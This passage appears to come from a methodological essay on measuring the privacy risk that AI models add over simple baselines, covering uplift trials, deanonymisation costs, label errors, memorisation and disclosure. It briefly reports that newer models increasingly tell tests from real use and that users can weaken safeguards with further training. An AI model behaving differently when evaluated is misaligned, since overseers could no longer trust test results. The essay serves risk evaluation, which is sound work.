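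| Includes both 0 and 5 | The trial has not settled the question |

The evaluator applies this rule twice, first comparing people who have only search with people who also have the model, and then comparing people who have only search with the model alone. The company can release the model without extra safeguards only if both intervals are entirely below 5 points. Requiring both makes it harder for a dangerous model to pass by luck, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. It also makes it harder for a harmless model to pass. A model with no advantage in either comparison has only about a two in three chance of passing both, though testing more profiles would raise that chance. If the trial is inconclusive, the safeguards stay until a larger trial settles the question.

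Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator publishes all of this, including the script's phrases, the prompt and the analysis code. Suppose people with search then score 75%, people who also have the model score 78%, and the model alone scores 83%. The first uplift is 3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.1. Because the interval includes zero, the model may not have helped people at all. The second uplift, from people with search to the model alone, is 8 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 11.5. Its standard error is slightly larger, about 2.1 points, because a single model is either right or wrong about each profile. The model therefore needs safeguards, since a fraudster could do better than the volunteers by accepting its answers without question.

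## What a matched or beaten baseline shows

When a simple method does as well as a frightening model, people often reason as follows:

1. A simple method is as accurate as the model.
2. So the model adds nothing.
3. So the model is not dangerous.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies a version of this reasoning to models that anyone can download. It holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". A baseline that matches the model's accuracy may not meet this condition, since a stalker may have no labelled profiles to train it on.

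Equally accurate methods can also give different answers about the same person. COMPAS and the crowd of online workers disagreed about nearly a third of the defendants. Similarly, a model that is as accurate as a formula may expose people whom the formula misses, and an attacker can use both.

A model that adds nothing to existing tools may still be dangerous, because the existing tools may be dangerous too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms, such as those from bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users, so a second model that is no more capable than the first can still increase the total harm if it brings in more users. As with uplift thresholds, comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a growing total, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the growth could be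 exponential.

A model that only matches the baseline at release may beat it later. The open-weight framework notes that users can get around a model's safeguards or weaken them with further training. If the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, so a mistaken finding that the model adds nothing is hard to correct.

### Cost and scale

Staab and colleagues spent 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles, which would have cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, roughly 1/240 of the time and a hundredth of the cost. Even a model that is only about as accurate as a person could create a new threat by making the work so much cheaper.

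The ratios somewhat overstate the model's advantage. The researchers ran eight copies at once, but eight people could also have split the reading, and each copy was about 30 times as fast as one person. The human readers were also writing an answer key, with ratings for certainty and difficulty, which takes longer than guessing quickly. Even if someone guessing quickly needed only a tenth of the time, the model would be about 11 times cheaper.

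How much GPT-4's savings matter depends on the number of targets. A stalker with one target saves about 13 minutes. For a fraudster with 50,000 targets, human readers would cost about $216,000 and need 10,800 hours, while GPT-4 would cost about $1,900.

Lermen and colleagues make the same argument about identifying anonymous accounts. Their models rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize. The models threaten "practical obscurity", the protection people had because unmasking them was possible but too expensive to do to everyone.

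This argument works well for human baselines but much less well for automatic ones. A keyword script or a two-variable formula costs almost nothing per person, and anyone with a computer and a list of names could have run one on millions of people decades ago. If a language model only matches such a rule, it has not made mass inference newly affordable.

The exception is a baseline that is expensive to set up. Suppose a classifier needs 1,000 labelled profiles, and labelling each one costs about $4.30, as human reading did in the Reddit study. GPT-4 costs about 4 cents per profile, so it would be cheaper for anyone with fewer than about 110,000 targets, even if the classifier cost nothing to run. Newer versions of GPT-4 soon cost a third as much, which would raise the break-even point to about 340,000 targets. Inferring another trait might also require new labels for the classifier, while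 a language model needs only a different question.

### What a tie reveals about the data

A strong simple baseline can make a privacy problem look worse, because more people can use a simple method to exploit it. If a few facts about makeup, or the brightness of a photograph, help reveal someone's sexual orientation, that person has lost some privacy whether or not anyone builds a neural network.

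The researchers who disagreed about the dating photographs all see a privacy problem, but they differ on where it lies. Kosinski emphasizes what algorithms can detect. He and Yilun Wang warn of "a threat to the privacy and safety of gay men and women" in the abstract of their study, which MindBlog's *Computerized Gaydar* (2018) reprints. In an interview with his business school, Stanford GSB (2021), he called people's digital footprints a "huge privacy issue" that was not fully appreciated when he began his research.

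Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, whose seven questions nearly matched the classifier for women, accept the privacy concern but attribute it less to AI than to mass surveillance. They note that the Stasi, the East German secret police, used only paper files and audiotapes. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang argues that people cannot protect themselves by masking or blurring their pictures, because even a thin border of background still carries information, and that companies and governments should take over the work of protecting them.

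These positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Kosinski and Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, list Leuner's thesis and Dawei Wang's study as successful replications. Both studies replicate the finding that dating photographs reveal sexual orientation, but they don't show that the shape of the face does, since a classifier that works on the background is no evidence for that.

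When a simple method performs as well as a model, restricting the model still leaves people the simple method, so the remedy has to limit who can collect the data or what they may do with it. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast anyone can download users' posts, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. They doubt that AI companies can block the matching itself, because it consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, which all look harmless. But limits on data have drawbacks too, because the posts that expose people are also what make a forum worth visiting.

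The argument from exposure still depends on how strong the baseline is. A proxy that barely beats chance reveals almost nothing about any one person. The rough estimate for men, based on facial hair, was far below the classifier's score, so restricting the classifier might still protect them. The photographs came from people openly looking for partners, but people who hide their orientation have the most to lose, and they may hide the telltale signs as well.

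### Why a model and a baseline tie

A tie with a baseline may mean that a simple proxy contains nearly all the useful information, or that nobody can predict the outcome well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) distinguishes "noisy" problems, in which the same input can lead to different outcomes, from problems in which the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Large neural networks dominate the second kind, but they rarely beat simple models on noisy problems with tabular data. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires in New York, no complex method improved on logistic regression.

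*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why. When outcomes vary randomly, complicated models fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases, so analysts use simpler models. Many different models then perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be very simple.

Inferring a hidden trait from text or a photograph falls between the two groups. The input is language or an image, where neural networks excel, but a rich person or a poor one could have written the same post. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a simple method will do as well as a neural network.

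The evaluator can estimate the highest accuracy a table of facts allows by grouping people whose recorded facts are identical and calculating the share of each group that has the group's most common outcome. Only large groups are informative, because a group of one always gives 100%. No two people write identical posts, so for text the evaluator can instead give the AI and the baseline another year of each person's posts. If both scores rise together, the amount of input was probably limiting them.

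Errors in the ground truth can also hide a gap. If a share *e* of yes/no labels is wrong at random, a method whose true accuracy is *a* will score

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, methods with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 77% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many cases. Errors that follow the proxy are worse, because a keyword script that makes the same mistakes as the labellers is marked correct on those cases and can tie with a better model.

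Researchers can check the labels by getting independent answers for a sample, ideally from the people themselves, and rescoring both methods. Sometimes the problem is the scoring rule. Staab and colleagues' two readers disagreed about 24 labels, but only seven of the disagreements were serious. The rest were near misses, such as one reader choosing Boston and the other Massachusetts.

Every method scores well on an easy test set, which leaves little room for a better method to score higher. On synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues released, GPT-4 got 94.7% right at the easiest level and 64.7% at the hardest. The evaluator should compare the methods on harder cases, but must not choose those cases by the baseline's mistakes. If the test includes only cases that the baseline got wrong, the baseline scores zero and even random guessing appears to beat it.

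Finally, the evaluator may have used the model badly. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 99% precision, the older method found 0.1% of people. Searching with summaries written by a language model found 4.4%, and adding a model that reasoned about the most likely candidates found 45.1%. An evaluator who had tested only the search step would have greatly underestimated the threat.

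Evaluators can check for this by trying other prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning, and by counting refusals separately. Many of the prompts that Google's models refused in the Reddit study included comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered an unrelated filter. Newer models are also harder to test because, according to the open-weight framework, they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A tie is more credible if the model's score has stopped rising despite several serious attempts to improve it.

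### Why a model wins

A model that beats the baseline needs the same scrutiny, because its input may contain the answer or a marker that correlates with it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment rather than the illness. The evaluator should remove such clues and test again, and also train a simple classifier on the clues alone. If that classifier scores well, the model may not have needed anything else.

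The model may also have memorized the cases. The clearest check is to test it on posts written after its training ended. Lermen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that memorization isn't the whole explanation. In their tests, more reasoning raised the share of people found at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but a model could also use the extra reasoning to connect memorized facts. Lermen and colleagues suspect that the training data included Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn.

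If the model scored well because it remembered posts from its training data, the people who wrote them would still be exposed, but the score would be weak evidence of the risk to anyone else.

When a complex model beats a simple baseline, the simplest explanation is often that the baseline was weak. Rudin criticizes comparisons that pit a decision-tree program from 1984 against a deep learning model from 2018 and treat the result as evidence that simple models are inaccurate. Logistic regression can also be too crude if it treats the effect of age as a straight line. A *generalized additive model* fits a separate curve for each variable and adds the results, so it is still easy to read but can capture a risk that falls quickly in youth and then levels off. The best check is to give someone who wants the simple method to win the same data and as much time as the model's developers had.

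### A tool people want and a capability people fear

When a simple rule matches an AI tool, a court or hospital has good reason to choose the rule. Rudin gives an example that matches COMPAS on the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

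People can check such a rule by hand. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If each has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one, compared with 3% for a rule that uses three facts. Not every error changes the score, but *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) cites cases in which people received wrong scores because of incorrect criminal records and had no way to correct them after the decision. A judge can also see what a visible rule leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

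A simple rule can still be unfair, but its unfairness is easier to see and debate. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by the definition that the news organization ProPublica had used to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. The three rules give only a yes or no, so a court that wants degrees of risk needs something else, perhaps a short points score.

Rudin proposes two possible legal duties for certain high-stakes decisions. The stricter would forbid an opaque model whenever an understandable model is equally accurate. The weaker would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate understandable methods are. She concedes that the stricter duty could discourage companies from useful work if applied too broadly. The weaker duty seems easier to defend, since it requires only the comparison that a careful evaluator would make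 anyway.

A tie is less reassuring when the concern is misuse, because nobody can make an attacker use the simple rule. If that rule has existed for years and the harm is still rare, something other than inference is probably holding attackers back. The evaluator needs to check whether the model removes that obstacle. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) similarly argues that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological weapons, and that better places to intervene may come later in the process.

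*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to look for the obstacle by breaking a harmful scenario into parts, estimating each part without language models, and then estimating what the models add.

Suppose the fraudster's 50,000 profiles include 20,000 parents. An old method finds 80% of them, and 1% of those who receive a fake message pay, so there are 160 victims. A new model that finds 88% would raise the number to 176. If the model also writes better messages, so that 2% of recipients pay, there would be 352. A test of inference alone would measure only the first, much smaller improvement.

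Absolute numbers matter here. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a percentage rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than the same percentage rise in fatal shark attacks. Likewise, a small percentage increase in a common fraud can hurt more people than a doubling of a rare one.

### What to conclude and disclose

| Result | Likely causes | Next check | Permitted conclusion |
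| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the model nor the baseline beats the constant guess | Unpredictable outcome, bad labels or poor prompting | Add information, relabel a sample and try other prompts | These methods did not show that the input reveals the trait |
| The model ties with a simple rule, and both beat the constant guess | A strong proxy, an easy test or poor prompting | Test harder cases and whether the model's score improves the rule's predictions | The data reveal the trait, and this test does not show that the model extracts more |
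| The model ties with people | Similar ability, or a shared bias in the answer key | Get independent answers and compare cost per person | The model matches these people and may still add risk at scale |
| A blind baseline matches the attack | The test gives away the answers without the supposed source | Randomize what goes into the source, or replace it with noise | The score is no evidence of a leak from that source |
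| The model loses to the baseline | Refusals, poor prompting or labelled data that only the baseline had | Try again with more effort and equal information | The score is a lower bound on the model's ability |
| The model beats every baseline | Real ability, leaked answers, memory or feeble baselines | Remove clues, use new cases and have an outsider improve the baselines | If the lead survives, the model extracts something these baselines miss |
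| The interval includes both zero and a gap that matters | Too few cases | Test more cases | The question remains open |

Readers can apply the table only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. The evaluator especially needs to state the baseline, because developers choose different ones, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether their baseline includes modern AI.

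A report should disclose:

- the exact claim, the imagined actor, and the smallest gap that would matter, all fixed before the test;
- every baseline tried, including the constant guess, with the date of the tools it uses;
- the information, labelled data, time and number of attempts that each method had;
- where the correct answers came from, how often they are likely to be wrong, and the base rate;
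- how the evaluator chose the cases, which ones were left out, and what checks were made for leaks and memory;
- the gap with its confidence interval, the number of cases that only one method got right, and the number of refusals;
- the cost of setting up each method and of running it on each person.
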